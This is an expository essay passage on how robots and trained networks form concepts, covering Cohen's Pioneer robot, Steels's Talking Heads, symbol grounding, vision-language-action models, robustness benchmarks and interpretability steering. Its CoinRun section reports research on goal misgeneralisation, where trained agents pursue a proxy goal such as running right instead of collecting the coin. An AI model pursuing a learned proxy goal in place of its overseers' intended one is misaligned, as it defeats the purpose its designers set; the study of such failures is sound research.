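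The robot can also use prototypes to plan. Cohen and colleagues report that Matt Schmill had the robot learn how likely each of its actions was to take it from one state to another. Suppose that when an object is straight ahead, driving forward brings it between the gripper's paddles 70% of the time, and closing the gripper then holds it 90% of the time. A robot whose goal is to hold an object can work backwards to a two-step plan with a 63% chance of success. Schmill's robot planned to reach states in which it could carry out one of its actions, and each attempt gave it new data for revising its prototypes. With more experience, it planned more often and more reliably.

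Cohen and Beal say that the robot had built a plan for a goal it chose itself. They call such goals the robot's own because its curiosity mechanism determines them. But the designers installed the curiosity, so the robot chose only a subgoal. The same is true of later curiosity-driven robots unless they can also change their curiosity drive.

The laboratory also compared the robot's clusters with human ones. A person sorted more than 150 episodes by hand. For over 90% of pairs of episodes, the person and the program agreed on whether the two belonged together. Oates, Schmill and Cohen (2000), in *Identifying qualitatively different outcomes of actions*, likewise report that the robot's models correlated surprisingly well with human models.

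The 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs of episodes belong in different groups. If a person sorts 150 episodes into ten equal groups, only 1,050 of the 11,175 pairs belong together. A program that put every episode in its own group would therefore agree with the person on about 91% of pairs. Agreement on the pairs that the person put together would be more informative.

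### Who checks the meaning

Cohen and Beal contrast two ways a machine's symbols can have meaning. In what they call conventional functionalism, people supply the meanings, and we say that the machine understands if we find its outputs appropriate. Their example is based on Eliza, a conversation program from the 1960s. If a user complains that it never takes out the trash, such a program can ask whether the user would like it to, because it has a rule for sentences that begin with "You never". It would not take out the trash even if someone connected it to a robot. A medical program can also be very useful even though "stiff neck" and "meningitis" mean almost nothing to it.

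The alternative is natural semantics, in which a system acquires and maintains its own meanings. Suppose the robot plans to reach an object by turning one wheel forwards and the other backwards. When it carries out the plan, it spins on the spot. Part of the plan's meaning, in Cohen and Beal's sense, is that it does not get the robot to the object, and the robot can discover this without being told by a programmer. Both kinds of system manipulate symbols according to their form, but in natural semantics the system, rather than a person, checks that the results make sense.

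They use Douglas Lenat's AM program to show why this checking matters. In the 1970s, AM found concepts in number theory by making small changes to definitions in the programming language Lisp. For example, a definition of when two lists are equal compares their items one by one. Removing the comparison leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, a step towards the concept of number. AM worked less well in other subjects, though it had seemed to be a general method of discovery.

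Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM had depended on a close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. A small change to Lisp code that defines a mathematical concept often produces another mathematical concept, but a small change to a Lisp description of something else, such as a battle, usually produces nonsense. AM rated how interesting its concepts were by rules that Lenat had written, and it could not test a concept against the things the concept was about. Cohen and Beal argue that only people can check the results of such a system, and that this makes systems with more than a little understanding too expensive to build.

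This argument is mainly about the amount of engineering required. Cohen and Beal concede that, for any specific task, a sufficiently motivated engineer could duplicate what a natural semantic system has learned, but they ask whether the planet has enough engineers to do this for everything people understand. Kirsh made a similar concession about the designer who installs 100 rules for household faults. Cohen and Beal's concession means that a robot's success on a given task is no better evidence of natural semantics than it was of concepts.

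Cohen and Beal think reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the value of states from a reward signal, could produce at least rudimentary natural semantic systems, because nobody has to specify the values. But they complain that in practice researchers adjust the reward signal and the description of the states until the system learns the values they wanted, so the result is again a conventional system.

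That complaint is too broad if it covers every case in which someone arranges the rewards. Dretske's rat learned to press the bar in a box that an experimenter built for exactly that purpose, yet the light still came to mean something to the rat. But the experimenter relied on the rat's existing hunger, whereas a programmer usually creates the reward along with the task. The rat can also learn things about the box that the experimenter did not intend, such as which corner is warmest. The complaint is most convincing for a system that can learn only what its designers adjusted it to learn.

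### What "wall" means to the Pioneer

Cohen and Beal's claims about their robot are hard to reconcile. They say that the robot knows how its sensors react when it drives into a wall but has "no concept of wall", because it does not represent the episode as one thing doing something to another. Yet in their summary they claim that the token "wall" means something to the robot, and that people share its understanding to the extent that they have had similar experiences with walls.

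The two statements are compatible if "means something" requires less than having a concept. The wall prototype predicts a bump, and the robot can use this prediction in its plans. The prototype is also the robot's own, in the sense that nobody wrote a description of what bumping into a wall is like. Rosenstein and Cohen say that the robot's labels could be arbitrary symbols and that the meaning comes from the predictions, so the robot would lose nothing if its labels were renamed, as in McDermott's test.

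The prototype represents the whole episode of driving into a wall, and no part of it represents the wall. Cohen and colleagues make this criticism of their own method. A robot with a prototype for rolling past a cup could not use it to obey the instruction "Turn toward the cup," because no part of the prototype represents the cup. Evans's creature with a single response to red tomatoes had the same limitation. BUMPING-INTO-A-WALL would be a better name for the prototype than WALL, though even this suggests parts that the prototype doesn't have.

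The Pioneer does better than Allen on the error-detection test. If it predicts a bump and none comes, the prediction conflicts with what it senses, and it can revise its prototypes. Allen made no predictions, so it had nothing to revise.

Cohen and Beal thought the missing step was representing roles, such as the thing that pushes and the thing it pushes. A robot that could do this might group objects by the roles they had played in its experience, for example as things that fit in the gripper or things that do not move. They wrote that a table leg would mean, to their robot, sudden deceleration followed by complicated attempts to get free. They admitted that it would be a stretch to call this a shared understanding of the phrase "table leg".

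Tim Oates, another member of the group, made some progress in separating things from episodes by teaching the robot words. His program searched recorded speech for recurring stretches of sound and then looked for what they referred to. For example, the program represents an object partly by the ratio of its height to its width, and people are most likely to say "square" when this ratio is close to 1. But they may be talking about something else, such as the object's colour. If half the remarks about square objects concern their shape, and 60% of those contain the word, the robot hears "square" in only 30% of all the remarks. It has to estimate the 60% without knowing which remarks were about shape.

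Cohen and colleagues report that the method learned words well enough for a robot to respond to spoken commands and for a program to translate words between English, German and Mandarin Chinese. They acknowledge that the program did not learn its representations of objects. Engineers supplied procedures for those, such as one that creates a new object whenever a patch of colour in the image is large enough. Their claim that no engineer ever implanted representations and provided them with interpretations is therefore too generous.

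### The Talking Heads

Oates's robot learned words that people already used. Luc Steels, who built the Lego robots, set up the Talking Heads experiment (1999 to 2001), in which machines had to invent both the categories and the words. Each site had two movable cameras facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. The agents were programs that could travel over the Internet between sites in cities such as Antwerp, Paris and Tokyo. Two agents at a time loaded into the cameras at a site, looked at the same part of the board and played a game.

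In a discrimination game, an agent has to find a category that fits one shape, called the topic, but none of the others in view. Suppose the topic is a triangle at horizontal position 0.3, where 0 is the left edge of the view and 1 is the right. The other shapes are at 0.7 and 0.9. An agent that has not divided horizontal position into categories cannot use it to tell the shapes apart, so it fails. It responds by splitting the range in half. The triangle is now the only shape in the left half, so the agent can pick it out next time. If it later has to distinguish shapes at 0.1 and 0.4, it fails again and may split the left half in two. It can do the same with vertical position, size or colour. Over time it keeps the categories that prove useful and discards the rest.

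A naming game adds a second agent. Suppose the triangle is also the only red shape. The speaker has picked it out as the one in the left half. It has no word for this category, so it makes one up, say "wabaku". The hearer does not know the word, so the game fails and the speaker points to the triangle. The hearer then runs its own discrimination game. If it finds that redness sets the triangle apart, it stores "wabaku" with the meaning red and a score of 0.5.

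In the next game, a blue shape is on the left and a red one is on the right. The speaker says "wabaku" and means the blue shape, but the hearer picks the red one. After the speaker corrects it, the hearer lowers the score for red to 0.4 and adds a second possible meaning, left half, with a score of 0.5. When the new meaning leads to the correct shape in a later game, the hearer raises its score to 0.6 and lowers the score for red to 0.3. Speakers adjust their scores in a similar way, so successful words spread through the population and most competing words fade.

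Over hundreds of thousands of games, the agents invented thousands of words, most of which never caught on, and developed a much smaller core vocabulary for distinctions such as left and right or red and green. Agents that joined later could learn this core vocabulary from the others. Some words stayed ambiguous, particularly where the shapes on the board seldom separated two possible meanings. If the large shapes had always been on the left, one agent could have used "wabaku" for large and another for left, and every game between them would have succeeded.

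### Whether agreement makes a use correct

A population seems to give a robot a standard of correctness that it lacks alone. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that someone who invents a private sign for a sensation has no standard for using it correctly, because whatever seems right to him will be right. A lone agent that splits horizontal position at 0.5 has a similar problem. Moving the split to 0.6 would not be a mistake, because only the agent's own practice set it at 0.5. In the Talking Heads population, an agent that moved its boundary would sometimes pick the wrong shape and receive a correction.

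The lone Pioneer is better off than this comparison suggests, because it can test whether its prototypes are useful. It uses them to make predictions, and whether the bump switch goes off doesn't depend on how the robot has sorted its experiences. But this test doesn't establish what a prototype is about. When a predicted bump doesn't come, the robot may have misclassified its situation, or it may have met a soft wall that its prototype describes poorly. Nothing in the robot distinguishes between these two faults.

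Agreement has the opposite weakness. A population can correct an individual that departs from common use, but its agreement cannot reveal an error that everyone makes. Suppose someone lights the whiteboard with a red lamp, as in the bottle-cap example. A white shape now looks red to both cameras, the speaker calls it by the word for red, and the hearer picks the right shape. The game succeeds although both agents have the colour wrong. People who share a language can also all be wrong, but they have a practice of giving reasons, so one of them can point out the lamp and the others can see why it matters.

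A shared vocabulary adds a standard of correctness, but only for using words as others use them. An agent that could also test its words by making predictions would be in a better position, because it could find that a word everyone accepts leads to bad predictions. The Talking Heads agents only played the game, so whether a shape was red affected only whether another agent could find it.

### What the designers still chose

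The main objection to calling these categories the robot's own is that people chose so much of what produced them. Stanton (2007) complains in *Grounding Oriented Design* that researchers who hope for robots that develop their own representations have overlooked how human designers ground every existing robot case by case. Cohen lists some of the help his group gave the Pioneer: they wrote the programs that made it act, divided its stream of readings into episodes, selected which sensor values to compare, and set a threshold for adding an episode to a cluster. They did not label the episodes or aim for particular clusters, so Cohen concludes that the robot's inventory of activities is its own.

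People also influenced what the robot encountered. Schmill and Cohen (1999) released recordings from a Pioneer 1 in trials designed to make it pass objects, push them, crash into walls and so on. If a program then groups the trials into the kinds the designer planned, the designer's concepts are part of the explanation. They don't explain all of it, since the program could have grouped the trials by speed or by the state of the battery.

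The choice of similarity measure can determine which categories a robot forms. Dynamic time warping put the quick and slow approaches to the wall in the same category. Rosenstein and Cohen's measure compares readings at the same moments before and after an event, without stretching them in time. In the last four readings before the bump, the quick approach gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and the slow one gives 2, 2, 1, 1. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so the program may well put the two approaches into different categories. Dynamic time warping is the measure needed to predict what the robot will hit, but predicting how hard it will hit requires something like Rosenstein and Cohen's measure.

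Rosenstein and Cohen's robot interacted at least five times with each of six objects, including a wall, a bucket, a ball and cups of different sizes. Their program summarized each sensor's recent history by comparing it with a small set of typical patterns, and the researchers chose how many patterns to allow. With one pattern per sensor, the program separated objects that fit in the gripper from the wall, but it could not reliably tell the ball from the cups, which set off the same sensors. With two patterns it could, because the ball rolled away when the robot stopped and so broke the gripper's front beam a second time. The program discovered this difference, but only after the researchers allowed it a second pattern per sensor.

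The Talking Heads agents also shared more than their words. They all divided each range in half, so their boundaries fell in the same places before they exchanged any words. Each hearer was also programmed to assume that a new word stood for whatever set the topic apart. Without this assumption, a hearer would treat a new word such as "wabaku" as meaningless noise.

One of Cohen's experiments, however, suggests that a program can find categories its designers did not give it. Simulated agents chased, avoided or crashed into each other, and a program that recorded only the distance between them found six typical patterns. In one, the agents approached each other so fast that they overshot, then turned round and touched. The researchers had written all the behaviours but had never noticed this one, so they cannot have put a category for it into the program. But the researchers, not the program,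 recognized it as overshooting.

### Building in no meaning

This objection stems from what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper of that name. He asked how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system rather than depend on the people who interpret it. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese characters and never to anything the learner understands.

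Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols with the senses. A system would keep copies of the patterns on its sensors and learn to detect the features that distinguish categories, perhaps with a neural network. It would then name these categories and combine the names. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can pick out a zebra without having seen one. "Stripes" can also apply to a shirt, so names can be combined in ways that a Pioneer prototype doesn't allow.

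Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed Harnad's proposal and several later ones in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). They proposed a strict test, the zero semantical commitment condition, under which a solution may not assume that the system already contains meanings or rely on someone who understands them to supply them from outside. The system may still have its own resources, such as perception and computation. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined passed. If a neural network learns from examples that people have labelled, the labels bring in the people's meanings. Removing the labels does not fully solve this, because designers can also bring in their meanings through the features and biases they give the network.

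Oates's word learner fails this test because it depends on human speakers and on procedures that engineers wrote for picking out objects. The Pioneer's prototypes do better, since the test clearly permits sonar and a memory for readings. It is less clear whether the test permits their similarity measure, which contains nothing about walls but which the designers chose partly because it yields categories that people find sensible. Steels argued in 2008 that experiments such as his had solved the problem. He gave his agents no categories or words, so the dispute is largely about whether the rules for playing the game already contain some meaning.

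### Animals start with biases too

The natural reply to the objection is that evolution chose animals' sensors, drives and similarity measures. Cohen and Beal cite work by the psychologist Marc Bornstein holding that infants are prepared from birth to recognize an object as the same in different lighting and from different distances and angles. Nobody concludes that the concepts infants later form belong to natural selection. By this reasoning, if built-in biases don't prevent an infant's concepts from being its own, they shouldn't prevent a robot's from being its own either.

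Any learner also needs something built in to start from. In his sketch of how a robot might form concepts, Müller noticed that each new attribute seems to require more elementary ones, a regress that never ends unless some attributes are basic. He suggested looking for these basic attributes in simple processes such as separating a figure from its background, which may occur in very early forms of life. Cohen and Beal reason similarly that either a small set of primitives underlies all meanings or we are born with every meaning we will ever have. A ban on all built-in biases would thus rule out every possible learner. Taddeo and Floridi avoid such a ban by allowing perceptual and computational resources, but they still have to say when a bias is already a meaning.

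One way to draw that line is to ask how much a bias determines in advance. A rule that groups similar readings leaves open whether the robot will form a category for walls, and a robot surrounded by cushions might not form one. A procedure that registers an object whenever it detects a patch of red determines far more, particularly in Rosenstein and Cohen's experiment, where the researchers had put a red mark on each object so that the robot could find it. An infant's bias towards seeing a moving cup as a single object falls in between, because it determines that the infant will perceive objects but not that it will have a category for cups.

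The reply is weaker as a defence of the robots' independence from their designers. People who understood walls and cups chose the Pioneer's sensors, trials and thresholds, and this partly explains why its categories fit the world. Natural selection works without a concept of an obstacle, so nobody's understanding explains why an animal's categories fit. This difference affects what the robot's success is evidence for, but it does not imply that the robot can do less with its categories than it could if the same biases had evolved. Dretske, at least, would treat the two cases alike, since he gave inherited wiring no more credit than installed wiring.

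Unlike the Pioneer robot, children learn to overrule their early biases about which things are similar. Toddlers assume that caterpillars and emus have the same kind of insides and that cars have something different, although a caterpillar looks nothing like an emu. Cohen and Beal describe this as a move from seeing that things look alike to understanding that they are alike. The Pioneer can revise its prototypes, but it cannot examine or rewrite the routine that computes similarity. If that routine groups things unhelpfully, the robot will keep forming unhelpful categories from new experience.

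Rosenstein and Cohen suggested a modest step further, in which a robot could start with many patterns for each sensor and gradually combine them until its performance became unsatisfactory. The number of patterns had determined whether a ball was classed as different from a cup, and the robot would now set that number itself. Someone would still have to tell it what counted as satisfactory.

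## Trained controllers in changed surroundings

Cohen's group chose the measure of similarity that the Pioneer robot used to sort its experiences. Engineers who train a deep neural network, a program with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, do not choose even that measure. They supply examples or a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network does well. Nobody writes a routine for avoiding obstacles or grasping cups. But the engineers pick the examples or reward with certain concepts in mind, and the network may learn to respond to something else that happened to accompany instances of those concepts in training.

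### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. A program can generate any number of levels. The coin is always at the far right, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting it.

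Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what an agent learns to pursue when its reward is always in the same place. They trained a network by reinforcement learning on levels where a coin worth 10 points lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The agent became good at getting there. When they moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, it still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

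An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so a success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. With the coin in random places, this agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and after passing it, kept moving to the right.

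In training, a rule that gives 10 points for touching the coin and a rule that gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end would have given the points in the same levels at nearly the same moment. Training adjusts the agent's parameters only in response to the reward received, so it could not favour an agent that pursued the coin over one that ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent tends to learn whichever cue is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

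Moving the coin in a few training levels means that going for the coin and running to the end no longer earn the same score. Suppose one agent always gets the coin, and another always runs to the end and hits a moved coin by accident half the time. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, the first agent averages 10 points and the second averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9. Although this difference is small, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents in the experiment much more likely to go for it. Doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

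In other games, agents needed more variation in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

An agent trained on moved coins passes the sorting test in more places, but the coin still comes with other cues, such as its colour and shape. In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line was in the way). If the trainers meant it to learn LINE, it had learned something closer to YELLOW THING. But a person rewarded only for finding yellow lines would not know which feature mattered either.

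### Wanting the wall, or just going right

The idea that the CoinRun agent wants to reach the end of the level also turned out to be too simple. The agent has a trained actor, which chooses the moves, and a trained critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training procedure uses these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

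They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but this one went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "go right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", but neither fits the goal the trainers intended, which was to reach the coin.

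Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. An agent shows it if it earns little reward in new surroundings but still behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. To make "as though" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The first averages over possible goals *R* and the second over fixed policies *d*, each weighted by a prior probability η:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

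*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

A path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable as an agent's path than as a device's. In a test on a small grid, a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as an agent's path and 30 as a device's, where lower means more probable, so it counted as goal-directed. A path that went astray because the starting point had moved scored 72 as an agent's path and 69 as a device's, so it did not.

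This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, since whether something has a goal depends on how well the goal predicts its behaviour. The possible goals in the grid are just squares, so a system can have a goal in this sense without any concept of what is on the square.

Moving the coin did not revise the agent's goals in any of the four senses, because nothing inside the agent changed. It only showed which of two goals, equally good in training, the agent's behaviour fitted. In another of their games, the agent behaved like the delivery robot that kept clearing a disused corridor. It earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It behaved as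 if keys, once a means of opening chests, were worth collecting for themselves, though a routine left over from training would produce the same behaviour.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Someone could tell a person learning CoinRun that the coin is the goal, and engineers can now train robots to follow instructions too. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model, a large trained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which a can of Coca-Cola stood on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. When asked to move the can to Taylor Swift, the robot did so, although the robot data used to train it contained nothing about her. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, said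 that the robot "had to understand the concept of Taylor Swift".

That is a stronger claim than the test can support. A robot that moved the can to a random photograph would succeed a third of the time. Repeated successes would show that the network could connect her name with her face and her face with a movement, which is impressive but close to the sorting test.

Engineers build such a model from a vision-language model, which has already learned to relate pictures to text from internet data. They then train it on recordings of robots, usually controlled by people, to predict the recorded movements from the images and the instruction. RT-2 and some later models produce movements the same way they produce words, using rare vocabulary items to stand for motor commands.

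Others add a smaller network, the action expert, which turns random numbers into movements. Suppose the recorded command for one joint is 0.4 and the random starting value is 0.9. In training, the action expert might receive the halfway value, 0.65, along with what the larger network has extracted from the images and instruction. It learns to output the whole change from the starting value to the command, 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. When the robot is running, the action expert applies its prediction in small steps, so five steps of −0.1 take 0.9 to 0.4.

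*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion parameters and takes images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds. It predicts 50 steps of movement at a time, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before using a new prediction. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so they switch to a new prediction at least every half second. A second model can break an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door", and a third can generate a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The robot therefore gets new subgoals as it works, but a person sets its overall task.

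The training still rewards only matching the recorded movements, so the coin problem can recur. Suppose that in every recording with a bottle of salad dressing on a certain table, the robot puts the bottle in a basket. The network can then predict the movements from the picture alone, without using the instruction. If half the recordings from the same table show the robot picking up a can of soup instead, a network that ignores the instruction will be wrong half the time.

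### Moving the bottle and changing the words

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where objects start. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements it has learned for each scene.

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the background. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. All three had scored above 90% on the original benchmark, but their success rates fell as low as 0% when objects moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, while the other two never succeeded.

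Individual examples suggest why. A model had learned to pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a meaningless string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movements. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, it grasped the soup, and when they took the bottle away, it closed its gripper on air. A model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

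*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change separately. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of the models under five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT and π0-fast are variants of OpenVLA and π0.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
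| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 67.7 |

Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' scores by 25.3 points on average, the second smallest drop among the seven changes tested. The models may have understood the new wording, or they may have relied little on the old wording. To find out, Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on one of the four groups of tasks, and did much worse only on the group with long tasks.

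They also changed what the robot had to fetch. In a scene where the models had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they asked for the tomato sauce, which was also in the scene. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup. As with the bees that checked only the lower shape, two explanations fit the results of the first test, and telling them apart required a test for which they predicted different results.

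Adding distracting objects made little difference to several of the models, but their success dropped sharply when the researchers moved the target. They may have relied more on a learned location than on recognizing the target, even when they reached for the right object among distractors.

### Newer models and unfamiliar homes

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training for them. It scored 83.86% on the variants with reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions, for a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the benchmark's official demonstrations. π0.5 came second overall, 2.1 points behind.

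These scores make it harder to argue that trained controllers just replay movements. They are weaker evidence that the controllers understand language, because a model that ignored the instruction could also do well when only the wording changed. *RoboSeed* states that its comparison does not demonstrate understanding of all language variations. LIBERO-PRO has a separate category for changed tasks, and *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows its protocol and reports results for changed tasks and reworded instructions separately, with 200 attempts for each. Averaging the two would hide whether a model does worse when the task changes than when only the wording does.

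Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 more directly, on real robots. They had noticed that a model often ignores language in scenes where the robot always did the same thing in training. In one training task, the robot put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had collected data only for the opposite direction. A network that relied on the scene alone would have done the usual task. π0.7 did significantly better than the company's earlier models on both tests.

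π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It did better than its predecessors on unusual requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". Generated pictures of the desired result improved its performance on such requests further. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is so broad that it is hard to say how new a given instruction is.

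Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Helix 2.5, made by another company, Figure, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where it had received no training. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. A version without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own figures and that no independent reviewers have checked them.

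One trained network can handle many unfamiliar objects without a new layer for each, so the coffee cup that Kirsh's can collector couldn't deal with is much less of a problem. Figure had trained the robots for the three tasks elsewhere, though, so the trials changed the home and the objects but not the purpose. A robot could make a stranger's bed very well and still be unable to work out that it should leave the bed alone because someone is asleep in it.

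People also still do much of the work of adapting robots to new tasks. Ai and colleagues got π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer by talking it through the steps. Engineers can then use a record of such coaching to train the model that issues the steps, so the robot can do the task without a coach. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced that outside developers could use its latest models. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), developers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model on it.

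### Finding "fast" inside the network

We can't tell from success rates whether anything inside the network corresponds to the trainers' concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for such counterparts in OpenVLA and π0-FAST (π0-fast in the table) and then altered them.

They used the fact that certain layers of the network produce their output as a weighted sum:

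output = *a*₁**w**₁ + *a*₂**w**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**w**ₘ

Each **w** is a fixed list of numbers, called a value vector, and each *a* depends on the current images and instruction. A value vector pushes the network towards some items in its vocabulary more than others. If the items it promotes most include several words about speed, it is a candidate for the concept "fast". Häon and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen value vectors from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it came from. Vectors with a recognizable theme were about as common in both, even though π0 had since learned to output only movements.

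To test whether these vectors affect the robot's behavior, they grouped 10 or 20 with a similar theme and replaced their *a* values with a fixed number, such as 10, while the robot was working. In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's arm move 27.73% further on average than the "slow" groups. The results varied a lot between settings, with effect sizes from −0.09 to 1.42, where 0 means no difference.

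They then tried π0-FAST on a real arm, after fine-tuning it on recordings in which the arm carried a toy penguin at various heights or a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions in these recordings did not mention height or speed. Strengthening the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and strengthening "slow" produced the slowest predicted movements. "High" and "fast" made little difference compared with leaving the network unchanged, possibly because its usual movements were already high and fast. Randomly chosen vectors also had little effect. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than strengthening the vectors.

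Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied how instructions affect movements in the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instruction, then restored the network's original activity at one layer and measured how much closer this brought the predicted movement to the recorded one. Swapping a word such as "left" for "right" had large effects in both models. But in GR00T N1.7, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object.

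These figures come mostly from a quick approximation of the method. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked it against the full procedure, the results correlated closely for GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089), so the π0.5 figures are less reliable. They also compared every prediction with the movement recorded for the original instruction. This can show that changing a word alters the movement, but not that the robot would follow the new instruction.

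A controller may contain the relevant information but not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used probes, small programs trained to detect information in a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the link between words and scene more than 99% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the failure occurred later, between that stage and the movements. That would explain how a model could encode "tomato sauce" and still reach for the soup.

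### What steering shows about concepts

Häon and colleagues' experiment avoids part of McDermott's complaint about suggestive names, because the researchers chose the label FAST from the words that the vector makes more likely, and no programmer had given a component that name. The effect on the arm also provides evidence, which a probe alone can't, that the network uses the vectors.

This evidence supports the fairly specific conclusion that some of the same internal states are connected both with words about speed and with how far the arm moves. Allen had no such states, because its forces were connected only with sonar and motors. The evidence also bears on the symbol grounding problem, since a word's connection with movement no longer depends on someone interpreting the output. However, people who already understood the words supplied the texts and recordings.

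But a control can change behaviour without being a concept. Turning the volume knob on a radio makes it louder, but the radio does not have the concept LOUD. An engineer who raised the constant *k* in Allen's force rule would make Allen move away from things more strongly without giving it the concept DANGER. The vectors do more than a knob because they are connected with words, but the experiments tested only whether strengthening them changed movement. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of vectors can mix up "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same vector may have a different effect in another model or task.

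A stronger experiment would look for effects that follow from what "slow" means. Suppose a robot has to bring soup before a timer rings. If strengthening "slow" only slows its arm, the vectors work like a speed control. If the robot also starts earlier when told it will have to move slowly, and expects to spill less soup, it is using information about slowness for several purposes. Altering the same vectors should then disrupt all these abilities together. If it disrupted only the arm's speed, the abilities would probably depend on separate mechanisms, and the case for a single concept would be weaker.

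### π0.7 and the four tests

Of the models described here, π0.7 has the best evidence of following instructions that go against its habits, so it is a good one to try the four tests on, using CUP as the concept.

π0.7 very probably passes the sorting test for many everyday objects, since it could hardly tidy unfamiliar kitchens without distinguishing cups from plates. A version of the soup-and-sauce test would make this firmer. The robot would receive the same request with the cup in its usual place, with the cup somewhere else, with a bowl where the cup usually is, and with no cup at all. It would pass if it followed the cup and did not grasp a substitute. π0.5's difficulties with moved objects are a reason not to take this for granted in its successor.

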